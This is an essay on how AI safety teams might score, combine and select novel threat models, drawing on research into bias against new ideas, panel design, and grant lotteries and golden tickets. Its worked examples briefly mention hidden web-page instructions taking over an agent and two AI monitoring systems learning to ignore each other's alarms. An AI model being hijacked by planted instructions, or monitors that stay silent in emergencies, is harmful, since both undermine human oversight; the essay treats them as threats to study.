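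Novelty ratings based on impressions are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues gave the top novelty score to the risk that users become unhealthily dependent on a chatbot, while noting that earlier research had documented that harm. Recording whether a search found a precedent is safer. Rietzschel's results suggest that rating novelty will change little by itself, so the final question has to mention novelty.

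The instructions below are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on a safety team.

1. Rewrite each note so that a colleague who missed the brainstorm can understand it. Give the setting, the cause, the steps and the damage, and ask the author to check the new version.
2. Merge two entries only if the steps match as well as the damage. Put anything that fits no category under "other", and score entries, not headings.
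3. If one step looks impossible, spend a few minutes looking for another way it could happen before marking the threat down.
4. Score plausibility from 1 to 5. Ask whether each step could happen, not whether it has happened before.
5. For likelihood and severity, enter the lowest and highest values you could defend. If you have no idea, enter 1 to 5.
6. Record whether you found a past incident, an entry on a standard risk list or an existing test, and the date of the search. Keep this out of the risk score.
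7. Note what a test would require. Do not lower any other score because a test would be difficult.
8. Answer two questions separately. Which threats carry the greatest risk? Among the threats without a precedent, which would do the most damage if they worked as described, and are plausible enough to be worth checking?

The third instruction follows Rietzschel's suggestion that people try to adapt an original but impractical idea before rejecting it. The seventh differs from OpenAI's published rules, which require risks on the main list to be measurable. Teams can decide separately whether to reserve places for answers to the second question in the last instruction.

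For the two monitoring systems, a completed entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting and cause | Two AI systems from different suppliers monitor the same network, and each adapts to the other's behaviour |
| Steps and damage | Each learns to treat the other's alarms as noise, until both stay quiet in a real emergency |
| Plausibility | 3 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 4 |
| Severity | 5 |
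| Risk score | 5 to 20 |
| Precedent | None found in incidents, risk lists or tests, as of the date of the search |
| What a test would require | Two such systems, a laboratory network and a few days |

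## Choosing the raters and combining their scores

Two teams with the same list and instructions could still keep different threats if they chose different raters or combined the scores differently. Researchers have studied both choices, but with people judging products, research proposals and business ideas rather than threats.

### Uncertain raters and unfamiliar ideas

People who feel uncertain may judge original ideas more harshly without realising it. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, they made 28 of 73 participants feel uncertain by telling them they might win extra money in a lottery. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words. Some people are faster when "novel" goes with "poison" and "useful" with "sunshine" than when the pairs are swapped. Researchers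 take this as a sign of an unspoken bias against creativity.

When the researchers asked directly, participants said they liked creativity about as much as practicality, and uncertainty made no difference to their answers. On the implicit test, the uncertain group leaned against creativity (a score of 0.15) and the other group leaned towards it (−0.23).

In the second experiment, 140 students wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that it has more than one. The two groups again differed on the implicit test but not in their stated opinions. They then rated the creativity of a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to keep the foot cool. Students who had argued for a single solution gave it 5.06 out of 7, and the others gave it 5.76.

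The second experiment therefore repeated the result of the implicit test with a different way of creating uncertainty. The result about the shoe is weaker evidence because the students rated no conventional product for comparison, so the essay may have made them stricter about everything. The implicit attitudes also explained little of the difference, which fell only from 0.64 to 0.56 once Mueller and colleagues took them into account.

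They suggest that asking people for the single best idea may cause the bias. A team picking 8 threats out of 40 is in a similar position. It can't remove the uncertainty, which is another reason to let raters enter a range.

Raters may also prefer ideas they have met before. Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch tested this in three studies in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?* In the first, 210 employees of a large car manufacturer rated ten ideas on a five-point scale. Each extra point of familiarity went with a score about 0.2 points higher, even after allowing for differences between ideas and between people. In the second, the same employees rated one randomly chosen idea again, and its average score rose from 2.59 to 3.57. That is a large increase for a second reading, but without a control group it is hard to know how much of it came from familiarity.

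The third study gives the best evidence. Researchers showed 283 students an idea about bicycles, distracted them with puzzles, and asked them to rate either the same idea or a different one of similar quality. Students who had already seen the idea rated it 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale.

Even a new idea can be familiar to a particular rater. The person who thought of the threat involving the two monitoring systems knows it well, and anyone who attended the brainstorm has at least heard of it. A rater who joins later won't have heard of it, but has probably known about hidden instructions on web pages for years. Greul and colleagues recommend choosing raters who are familiar with different ideas, so that their preferences partly cancel out.

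They also found that each further point of familiarity raised the score by less than the one before. If the same is true of threats, having everyone read the whole list a few days before scoring it should help the unfamiliar entries most. This is a guess, since the employees and students were rating things they might like. Familiarity could make a threat easier to imagine, but could also make it seem less alarming.

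### Failing to notice what is new

A rater may also fail to see that an idea is original. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, asked 181 students to imagine managing an advertising agency. The students read emails between the members of six teams and rated the originality of each team's campaign from 1 to 5. The researchers had written the campaigns to have low, medium or high originality. The students' ratings of the highly original campaigns were off by an average of 1.23 points, and were usually too low, compared with average errors of 0.83 and 0.91 for the other two kinds.

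Irrelevant emails and extra team members somewhat increased the errors for highly original campaigns. Writing a paragraph or two about a campaign's originality before rating it reduced the error to 0.91, compared with 1.29 in the other conditions, but only when the emails contained no distractions. Writing about the team's general performance helped very little.

The students may not have been the ones who were wrong. Licuanan and colleagues published the emails for the highly original health club campaign, in which the team mainly discusses discounts and gift certificates for members who bring a friend. Three psychologists had given the highly original campaigns an average of 4.7 out of 5, but a student who had seen many such offers might reasonably have disagreed. Still, a safety team could have raters write one sentence on what is new about a threat before they score it, which would take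 very little time.

Managers seem to have similar difficulties. *Seeing Value in Novelty* (Venkataramani, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment and two studies of managers judging their own employees' product ideas. Managers generally disfavoured novel ideas, but less so if they got advice from a wide variety of people. They also viewed a novel idea more favourably if many colleagues asked the employee behind it for advice.

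The finding about managers' networks is a reason to pick raters who talk to people outside their own team. The finding about employees is a reason to remove authors' names from the list, because a novel threat suggested by a new member of staff may otherwise score lower than the same threat suggested by a popular colleague.

### Specialists and outsiders

Specialists may be the harshest critics of a good unusual idea in their own field, even though they might be expected to recognise it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored them without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

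Researchers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about one point out of ten between the closest and the most distant. The choice of raters greatly affected the ranking, because using only the scores of each proposal's closest experts would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places.

Highly novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how unusually a proposal combined medical topics, and the lower scores went mainly to the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. They adjusted for the applicants' publications and the proposal's topic and length, but could not rule out that the most novel proposals were less promising.

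The specialists were no harsher on novel proposals than on other proposals in their field. Replacing them with outsiders would therefore raise scores in general without helping novel ideas in particular. It might also lead to worse choices, since the specialists seemed better at telling the strongest proposals apart.

The main danger for a safety team is a panel drawn too heavily from one field. If all five raters specialise in cybersecurity, they may mark down the cyber threats and be too generous to the threat about hospital notes. When every rater scores every threat, a rater who is strict about everything lowers all the scores equally, so no threat is put at a disadvantage. This does not correct for raters who are strict only about their own subject, so the team also needs raters from several fields.

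Evidence from company records also supports using mixed panels. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) studied 556 research proposals at an engineering consultancy, where panels of senior staff decided how much of the requested money each proposal would get. The researchers measured novelty as the share of topic pairs in a proposal that had never appeared together in the company's directory of expertise. Panels granted the largest share of the requested money when about a quarter of the pairs were new. About two fifths of the proposals were more novel than that, and the most novel were the least likely to receive the full amount requested.

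How steeply funding fell depended on the panel:

| Circumstance | Effect on highly novel proposals |
|---|---|
| Panel members had varied expertise | They lost less funding |
| The panel had a heavy workload | They lost more funding |
| The panel reached the proposal late in a meeting | They lost more funding |
| A panel member worked in the applicant's office | No benefit, although conventional proposals gained |

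The panels considered an average of 44 proposals at a time, about as many as the threats on the invented long list. A team could split such a list over two or three sessions and give each rater the entries in a different random order, so that the same threats don't always come last. However, the finding about order comes from a single panel, and the whole study covers one company that did not assign panels at random. Criscuolo and colleagues also had no record of how the projects turned out, so it is unknown whether panels that funded more novel projects chose better.

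In an article about the research, Criscuolo recommends bringing in outside experts who have no relationship with the applicants. The pharmaceutical company GlaxoSmithKline has done this to judge plans from its competing research units, and Criscuolo argues that non-disclosure agreements can protect secrets. A safety team could ask a nurse to score the threat about hospital notes and a network operator to score the one about missed alarms. Neither would need to see the rest of the list, which may include details that the team should not share. But an expert who scores only one entry may use the scale differently from the other raters, so the team should also send each expert a few ordinary entries for comparison.

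### What disagreement means

People seem to disagree more about the value of novel ideas, and then take the disagreement as a bad sign about the idea. Johnson and Proudfoot (2024) concluded this from five studies, described in the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*. In one, participants rated the novelty of 1,088 business ideas from the television show *Shark Tank*. Other participants then judged the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel.

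Erman reports in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial* that judgements varied 7.28% more for novel ideas. Audiences at the Sundance Film Festival also disagreed more about films in its experimental categories. In another of the studies, 401 investors looked at graphs of other people's opinions of a product. The average was the same in every graph, but investors were 18% more likely to invest when the opinions were close together.

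Johnson's explanation is that people share fewer points of comparison for something new. Before becoming a researcher, Johnson led an army unit that cleared roadside bombs in Afghanistan, and proposed that soldiers leave their armoured vehicles to look for signs of buried explosives. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, while others doubted Johnson would survive two weeks. The critics were thinking of Iraq, where the bombs were different and the army's detection equipment worked better.

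A study of sandwiches supports this explanation. Hospitality workers disagreed more about how well a sandwich would sell when it was unusual. When the researchers asked instead about a restaurant that specialised in sandwiches nobody had tried, the workers disagreed more about the ordinary ones. According to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas*, the remaining study was about abstract art.

In the grant competition, by contrast, scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest. The two findings may be compatible, because the grant raters were all medical researchers reading proposals in a standard format, which gave them more points of comparison than film audiences have. An increase of a few per cent could also have gone undetected in the grant scores.

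With a difference that small, disagreement is a poor way to identify novel threats. People can also disagree about a familiar threat, or agree that a novel one is nonsense. Bavato, in *With New Eyes*, more optimistically proposes that controversy over a novel idea indicates how likely it is to earn recognition. Disagreement is at least a good reason for a safety team to ask the raters what they were thinking of.

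Some experts count disagreement among reviewers in a proposal's favour. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) studied biomedical scientists who had won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which largely ranks proposals by their average score. The scientists saw real project summaries, each with 30 invented reviewer scores, and ranked four projects at a time. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse on a nine-point scale if the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, was higher by one.

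The scientists who knew a subject best had the strongest preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about. But in a second experiment, scientists whose budget was cut tended to drop those projects. A team that can keep only 8 of 40 threats faces a similar constraint. The scientists were also choosing based on hypothetical scores, so their choices do not show that controversial projects lead to better science.

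### Five raters and two threats

The rule for combining scores matters most when raters disagree strongly. Suppose five raters score two threats from 1 to 10 on how much each deserves a place on the short list. The familiar threat, a web page that takes over an agent, gets 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6. The novel one, the pair of monitoring systems, gets 10, 9, 2, 3 and 3. This is far more disagreement than the experiments suggest is likely, but it makes the differences between the rules easy to see.

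| Rule | Familiar threat | Novel threat | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2 | 5.4 | Familiar |
| Median (the middle score) | 6 | 3 | Familiar |
| Mean plus a tenth of the variance | 6.2 | 6.5 | Novel |
| Keep anything that two raters score 9 or more | Not kept | Kept | Novel |

The third rule roughly matches the preferences of the scientists in Carson and colleagues' study. The variance is 0.16 for the familiar threat and 11.44 for the novel one, so the novel threat gains 1.1 points and moves ahead.

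The median is the worst rule for a threat that only a minority understands. The novel threat's median would still be 3 if its two highest scores were both 4. This limits the influence of a rater who exaggerates, but it also discards the opinion of the two people who may know something the others don't.

The mean uses every score, and it works well if the raters have similar knowledge and their mistakes are random. Adding raters then makes it more accurate. But if every rater scores novel threats one point too low, the mean for those threats will also be one point too low, however many raters there are.

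The fourth rule protects threats with a few strong supporters, but it also protects bad ideas with a few strong supporters. Suppose that a rater has a 40% chance of giving 9 or more to a novel threat that is real, and a 10% chance of giving it to one that could not happen. If the raters judge independently, the chance that at least two of the five do so is 1 minus the chance that none does and the chance that exactly one does:

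Real threat: 1 − 0.6⁵ − (5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴) = 0.66

Impossible threat: 1 − 0.9⁵ − (5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴) = 0.08

The rule keeps about two thirds of the real threats and a twelfth of the impossible ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how many of the 10 novel threats on the list are real:

| Real threats among the 10 | Real threats kept, on average | Impossible threats kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
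| 6 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the last row, half of the threats the rule keeps are worthless. A team might accept that if it could quickly check each threat before giving it a place on the shortlist, but probably not if it would spend months on each one.

The rule also becomes looser as the panel grows. With ten raters it would keep 95% of the real threats but 26% of the impossible ones, so a team that adds raters should require more high scores. If any one of five raters could keep a threat, 41% of the impossible ones would stay on the list. These percentages depend on the invented chances of 40% and 10%, and nobody knows the true figures for safety teams.

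No rule based on the scores alone can determine which side is right. The two enthusiasts may have run networks with several monitoring systems, while the other three have not. Or the three sceptics may know that suppliers already test for this problem, while the enthusiasts were impressed by a good story. Johnson advises finding out what each person is comparing the idea with and giving more weight to the most relevant comparison. The team could therefore ask raters to give a written reason for any score of 9 or more, or 3 or less, and read the reasons before applying a rule.

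### Scoring before discussion

The calculation for the fourth rule assumed that the raters did not influence one another. If one person announces a 10 and a colleague gives a 9 as a result, the rule counts one opinion twice.

A small experiment suggests that people do follow one another in this way. Fleury, Agnès and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Social Influence on Idea Selection in Creativity Workshops*, had 30 engineering students choose ideas for improving their training. Each student saw six sheets of ten ideas and put stickers on the three most relevant ideas on each sheet. A second person, secretly working with the researchers, placed three stickers at random on each sheet, going first on half of the sheets and second on the others.

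On average, 3.7 of the students' 9 choices matched the other person's when the students chose second, compared with 2.8 when they chose first and 2.7 expected by chance. The other person's influence therefore changed about one choice in nine, even though that person's picks were random. Half of the students said they had felt influenced.

The other person was a fellow student, and Fleury and colleagues expect a manager or a whole group to have more influence. They recommend that people record their choices privately. The experiment did not measure whether copying led people to choose fewer original ideas. Copying could help a novel threat if its supporter spoke first, but if most raters prefer familiar threats, the first speaker is more likely to support a familiar one.

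A team could collect all the scores before anyone talks, then discuss the threats whose scores differ most and let people change their scores. This resembles brainstorming alone and then together. The team should keep both sets of scores to see whether novel threats tend to lose points in discussion.

Some of the spread in scores will be accidental. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the same person may score identical text differently when asked twice. The team could roughly gauge how consistent its raters are by including three or four threats twice, some distance apart on the list. If someone gives the same threat a 4 and later a 7, a three-point gap between two raters is weak evidence that they disagree.

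### Intuition or analysis

Raters could score each threat quickly by intuition or think it through. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on train travel, intuition led to more original choices than analysis. Wronska suggests this is because careful thought draws attention to what might go wrong in practice, which makes original ideas look worse.

Ritter, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2012), in *Creativity*, also found that conscious thought did not help people pick their most creative idea. They asked 112 students how to make waiting at a shop's till more bearable. Some wrote down ideas immediately, some thought about the problem for two minutes first, and some spent the two minutes clicking on circles on a screen. They all then picked their own most creative idea. The students who had clicked on circles agreed with trained raters most often, and those who had thought about the problem did no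 better than those who had started immediately. An experiment with 68 other students gave the same result, and in that experiment the distracted students were also better at naming their least creative idea.

The students were distracted before they wrote down their ideas, not between writing and choosing, so these results don't support having a team take a break between reading the list and scoring it. The students also picked from a handful of their own ideas, and Ritter and colleagues asked for the most creative one, not the best.

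Other evidence favours more thought. Writing about originality made the students in the advertising experiment more accurate, and novel proposals did worse when the engineering panels were overloaded. But Blair and Mumford's students were fairer to original ideas when they had to hurry. The results may depend more on what people think about than on how long they think. Someone who spends ten minutes looking for practical problems will probably find some, but may come to appreciate the idea if they use that time to work out what is new.

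Intuition is also harder to trust for threats than for ways to promote train travel. People develop good instincts by finding out whether they were right, and safety teams rarely find out whether they were right to reject a threat. A rater could record a quick first score, then a second one after studying the entry. If novel threats regularly score lower the second time, the team can check whether the reasons are good.

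### Language models as raters

A language model could score all 40 threats in minutes, so a team might add one to the panel or replace the panel with several. A model may or may not favor familiar ideas as people do. The team can test the model it plans to use by having it score pairs of threats, one familiar and one novel, that several experts consider equally plausible and equally severe. If it consistently scores the novel ones lower, it is biased against them, at least relative to the experts.

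Another test would use threats that were novel when first described and later came true. If a model read about the incidents during training, the threats would no longer be novel to it, so the team would have to use incidents more recent than the model's training data.

Five runs of one model are also not five independent raters. The simulated experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, varied less than human ones. In the extreme case, all five runs give the same score, so the rule that requires two high scores depends on a single judgement. If the model's chances of giving a high score were the same as those assumed for each human rater, the rule would keep 40% of the real novel threats instead of 66%, and 10% of the impossible ones instead of 8%.

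## Reserving places for novel threat models

If every rater scores novel threats too low, no way of combining the scores will correct the mistake. A team can work around this by setting aside some of its time for novel threats, or by letting one person's choice or a random draw override the average. Research funders similarly worry that expert panels reject unusual proposals, and several have tried such rules in actual funding decisions.

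### A fixed number of places

The simplest rule is a quota. Before anyone sees the scores, the head of the team decides how many of the 8 places to reserve, and a non-voter checks which threats lack a precedent. The team fills the ordinary places from the top of the ranking, and the raters then fill the reserved places from the remaining novel threats. On the invented list, where a quarter of the threats are novel, one reserved place guarantees a survival ratio of at least 0.5, and two guarantee at least 1. Threats in reserved places also get working time, which threats on a second list like OpenAI's Research Categories may not.

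The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) runs something close to a quota. Its 1000 Ideas programme funds only radically new or risky research and awards about 20 grants a year, compared with about 300 in the fund's main programme for individual projects. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, recommend keeping it separate. They expect that larger budgets and stricter demands for feasibility in a merged programme would make selection cautious again, though they had no merged programme to compare it with.

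A quota is easy to game because a threat only has to be labelled novel to qualify for a reserved place. An author could make a familiar threat look novel by moving it to an unusual setting, for example by describing a web page whose hidden instructions take over an agent in a veterinary clinic. Whoever checks for precedents should therefore search for the mechanism as well as the setting. Raters may also start to treat the reserved places as the only ones open to novel threats, and reject a novel threat that would have earned an ordinary place. A team can check for this by counting the novel threats in its ordinary places before and after it introduces the quota.

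### One person's right to keep a threat

A golden ticket lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has used one since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme, where it calls the ticket a decisive vote. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three of the panel's 21 members independently rate each anonymous proposal. In 2025 up to 350 researchers could apply, so each reviewer would have read up to about 50 proposals and could cast a decisive vote for one.

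According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, the foundation then ranks the proposals, taking the decisive votes into account. Staff and a working group check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants, and the board makes the final decision. The foundation tries to fund every proposal with a decisive vote, so a single reviewer has great influence over whether a proposal is funded but can't guarantee it.

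In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) describes several ways golden tickets can fail. Reviewers may leave them unused because they don't want to risk their reputation on an odd proposal. They may also use them on a personal favourite, or on a proposal that would have won anyway. Reviewers who use their tickets before the panel's discussion don't know which proposals need saving, but if they wait until afterwards, they may lose their nerve because everyone else disliked the one they wanted.

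A safety team could show its raters the anonymous scores and collect the tickets before anyone talks. Feliciani suggests asking for a written reason, including why the reviewer expects the others to reject the proposal. The team should also stop raters from using tickets on their own threats, although two of them could still agree to support each other's.

If each of five raters had a ticket for a full place, they could fill five of the eight places with threats that only one rater supports. A ticket for a short trial would use far fewer resources.

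### Drawing lots above a minimum standard

In a partial lottery, experts decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the winners are drawn at random from those. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has awarded its grants of up to £10,000 this way since 2022. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposes ranking applications and drawing lots only for a middle group near the funding line, where reviewers often disagree. The Swiss foundation introduced a system of this kind in 2022, according to the University of Zurich's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*.

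A draw removes the preference for familiar ideas from the last step, but it can't help an idea that experts have already excluded. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals directly and may draw lots among those just below. NERC's *'Pushing the Frontiers' Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) notes that the draw cannot undo bias in how the panel grades proposals. For example, the draw could not have helped the few applicants under 30, because none of them ranked high enough to enter it. To avoid excluding novel threats in the same way, a safety team should base its minimum standard for entering the draw on plausibility alone, not on total score or ease of testing.

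Even then, a draw among all plausible threats doesn't reserve a place for novel ones. In the earlier invented breakdown, 24 of the 40 threats are plausible and 6 of those are novel, so a draw from all 24 would pick a novel threat only a quarter of the time. A team that wants to reserve a place for a novel threat has to draw from those 6.

An author could also roughly triple a threat's chances in the draw by splitting it into three versions. Villum faced a similar problem in 2025, when it used a lottery to cut 1,207 expressions of interest to the 350 researchers who could apply. It forbade several members of a research group from entering the same idea, and published its calculation so that entrants could check the result. A safety team could draw a slip of paper in front of everyone, but it must accept the first result, because the choice is no longer random if the head of the team can draw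 again whenever an embarrassing threat comes up.

### A short trial before a full study

A trial tests the most doubtful step of a threat. The author and a tester agree on which step that is, write down what result would count as a warning sign, and spend two days looking for it. Someone other than the author then decides whether the threat deserves a full study.

For the two monitoring systems, the tester could stage emergencies in a laboratory and count the alarms. For the hospital threat, the tester could compare notes written before and after a ward started using an AI summariser.

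The main danger is that the team will choose whichever threats are easiest to test, which would restore the preference for testable threats that the reserved places were meant to offset. A very short trial can also miss a real problem and give false reassurance. An author who wants a threat promoted has an incentive to propose testing a step that nobody doubted, so the tester should have a say in which step is tested.

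The closest evidence comes from small research grants. The 1000 Ideas programme gives researchers up to about €175,000 for two years to explore an idea, while grants in the fund's main programme are usually larger and last four years. The fund has spent €16.3 million on 1000 Ideas, and grant-holders report raising €47.5 million in further funding for their projects. Vingre and colleagues see this as a sign that the small grants work. But they do not compare it with what unsuccessful applicants raised elsewhere, so grant-holders might have raised some of the money anyway. The grants also last two years, which makes them very different from a two-day trial.

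### What the funders measured

Although several funders adopted these rules partly to help unusual ideas, hardly anyone has measured whether the chosen ideas were more unusual:

| Funder and rule | Novelty of the chosen proposals | Later results | Fairness or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villum, golden ticket | Not measured | No comparison with other rules | Success rates of men and women |
| British Academy, partial lottery | Not measured | Not yet known | Diversity of applicants and award-holders |
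| Swiss National Science Foundation, ranking and lottery | No known evaluation | No known evaluation | No known evaluation |
| NERC, partial lottery | Not measured | Not measured | Success rates by age, sex, ethnicity and disability |
| Austrian Science Fund, partial lottery | Applicants' earlier papers only | Yes, for the whole programme | Applicants' opinions |

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), which favours a different approach, cites one published study of Villum's rule, based on interviews and surveys about how grant-holders perceive risk. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025) analysed 2,041 applications to the programme in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, but they studied differences between men and women. Feliciani points out that few proposals win only because of a golden ticket, so better evidence will take a long time to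 collect. The US National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 proposes trials of the rule.

In *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023), the British Academy reported early signs that its award-holders were more diverse. Its chief executive later told Times Higher Education, in *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), that rejected applicants were more accepting of the outcome. NERC found somewhat smaller gaps in success rates between groups than under its earlier schemes, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. These results are about fairness to people and are weak evidence of fairness to unusual ideas, because an underrepresented applicant may propose a conventional project.

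The Austrian evaluation comes closest to measuring novelty. Two board members score each proposal from 1 to 5, and the best usually go to an international jury. The jury picks some winners outright and puts other proposals into a pool for the draw. If a proposal's average score is below 4 but its two scores differ by more than two points, it goes into a separate group that jury members may read but don't have to. A recent call with about 220 applications had around 10 such proposals.

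Vingre and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' novelty, so they measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers. Outside the lottery, applicants whose papers drew on an unusually wide mix of fields were slightly less likely to get a grant (by about 2 percentage points for each standard deviation). In the lottery, such applicants were about 10 points more likely to get one. Vingre and colleagues conclude that the lottery gave novelty more weight.

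That conclusion is hard to accept. In a fair draw, an applicant's earlier papers cannot affect the chance of winning, so a lottery can remove a penalty for novelty but cannot reward it. If the draw was fair and the analysis included only the people in it, the extra 10 points must be luck. The evaluators say that few applications reached the lottery and that its results are only indicative.

Their survey suggests that the jury could identify risky ideas without a lottery. Among applicants who won outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. Only 30 outright winners and 39 lottery entrants answered, so these differences may be due to chance. Still, the programme tells its jury to look for radical ideas, and telling people what to look for also worked in Rietzschel's experiment on creative choices.

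The evaluators also found that, after the grants, successful applicants' papers came to draw on a slightly wider mix of fields than those of unsuccessful applicants, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Average citations did not clearly change, but citation results varied more than for the fund's ordinary grants, as expected from riskier research. About a fifth of grant-holders said their original approach had failed. These results reflect the whole programme, including its small grants and anonymous proposals, so none of them can be attributed to the lottery.

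Controlled experiments would help, but *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) warns that many would need large samples and cost more than they first appear to. A safety team that chooses 8 threats at a time would find it even harder to prove that its rule works.

### Five trials or one more study

A simple calculation shows when reserved places are worth having. Suppose a full study takes ten days and a trial takes two, so a team can run five trials of novel threats in place of its eighth study. All the threats would do equal damage if they were real. The full study of the eighth-ranked familiar threat has a 10% chance of finding a real problem. Each novel threat has a 5% chance of being real, and a trial detects a real one 60% of the time.

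Chance that one trial finds a real threat: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

Chance that at least one of five trials does: 1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.14

The trials do better, at 14% against 10%. They would break even if the chance that a novel threat is real, *p*, satisfied

1 − (1 − 0.6*p*)⁵ = 0.10

which gives *p* = 0.035, or about 3.5%. Below that, the team would do better to study the familiar threat. Other assumptions give different results:

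| Change to the example | Five trials find a real threat | The familiar study finds one | Break-even chance for a novel threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Novel threats have a 10% chance of being real | 27% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Novel threats have a 2% chance of being real | 6% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Trials detect only 30% of real threats | 7% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Trials take longer, so there is time for only three | 9% (three trials) | 10% | 5.8% |
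| The familiar threat has a 20% chance | 14% | 20% | 7.3% |

Each of the last four changes makes the trials the worse choice. Nobody knows the true figures for safety teams, and few people could tell a 3% chance that a threat is real from a 5% chance. But if the raters think that most of their novel threats have only about a 1% chance of being real, five trials would have only about a 3% chance of finding a real one, and the team should not reserve the place.

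The calculation also assumes that the five threats are unrelated. If all of them depend on the same doubtful idea, such as AI systems learning to adapt to each other, they might all be real or all be impossible. The chance of finding at least one real threat would then fall to about 5%. A team should pick threats that don't all depend on the same idea.

False alarms could wipe out most of the advantage. Suppose a trial gives a warning sign for 5% of the threats that are not real. Five trials would then produce an average of about 0.24 false alarms and 0.15 correct detections. Following up every warning with a ten-day study would add an average of 3.9 days, for a total of 13.9. If the team spent that time on familiar threats instead, with the same 10% chance of finding a real one every ten days, it would find an average of 0.14, almost as many as the trials. The team should have a second person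 repeat any trial that gave a warning sign before starting a full study.

### When a reserved place displaces a known danger

Every place reserved for a novel threat removes a familiar one from the shortlist, and that familiar threat may be the one that later hurts people. This objection is serious because the familiar threat usually has better evidence behind it.

How much the team loses by reserving a place depends on which threat it gives up. If it reserves one place out of 8, it still studies the seven threats it scored highest and gives up only the eighth. In the example, the team exchanges a 10% chance of finding a real problem with the familiar threat for a 14% chance of finding one in the trials of novel threats. If the familiar threat would do twice as much damage as a novel one, the trials would need about a 20% chance to be equally worthwhile, so each novel threat would need a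 7.3% chance of being real.

The objection is stronger for a small team. If there are only two places, reserving one means giving up the second most important threat on the list. Such a team could spend two days on one trial instead of reserving a whole place. Reserved places should never displace a risk that the law requires the team to assess, or an attack already under way.

If the ordinary ranking already includes a novel threat, the team can count it towards the quota and keep the threat ranked eighth. If the team does drop the eighth threat, it can put that threat first in line for the next free ten days, so that the same one isn't dropped every time.

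### When to stop or promote a threat

Without a time limit, somebody's favourite theory can occupy a reserved place indefinitely. Under the example's assumptions, a novel threat that starts with a 5% chance of being real has only about a 2% chance after a trial finds nothing. That is below the break-even point, so the team would do better to stop and try a different threat. If the trial finds a warning sign, the chance rises to about 39%, even allowing for false alarms, and the novel threat then deserves a full study much more than the familiar one, which has a 10% chance.

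The team could use this rule, which nobody has tested:

| Result of the two-day trial | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The doubtful step happens, and a second person can repeat it | Gives the threat the next free place for a full study |
| The doubtful step happens once, but nobody can repeat it | Allows one more two-day trial |
| The trial breaks down or cannot answer the question | Allows one more two-day trial of a different kind |
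| The doubtful step does not happen | Ends the work and records what new evidence would reopen it |
| A second trial settles nothing | Ends the work in the same way |

The team should agree on the rule before the trials start, and someone other than the threat's author should apply it. Otherwise an enthusiastic author can always argue that two more days would settle the matter. The Austrian programme has a similar limit, in that unsuccessful applicants can resubmit a proposal to the next call only if the jury judged it worthy of funding.

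A threat that earns a full study should also lose its reserved place. The team now has a test for it, so it is no longer novel by the definition used here. In later rounds it should compete with the familiar threats, and the reserved place can go to another novel threat.

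## Checking what the selection threw away

A team can find out whether it is losing novel threats only if it keeps a record of the threats it rejected as well as its short list. It needs to write down all 32 rejected threats, and its reasons for rejecting them, before anyone knows which of them will prove real.

### A record of rejected threats

The record can be a table with one row for every candidate on the long list, chosen or not. If the team rejected the invented hospital threat, its row might contain this:

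| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Staff change how they write notes to suit an AI summariser, and details disappear from patients' records |
| Novelty | No precedent found on 1 March, by someone outside the selection |
| Scores | Every rater's scores, before and after discussion |
| Result | Rejected, ranked 17th of 40 |
| Main reason | Plausible, but a test would take months |
| Look again | 1 September, or sooner if a hospital reports missing details |

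The person who checks for novelty should finish before seeing any scores. Someone who knows the team rejected a threat may be tempted to call it nothing new, which would make the selection look fairer than it was.

The main reason recorded for rejecting a threat should be specific, because "low priority" only repeats that the team rejected it. If most of the rejected novel threats are marked "hard to test" and most of the rejected familiar ones are marked "unlikely", the team can see without doing any statistics that it tends to reject the two kinds for different reasons.

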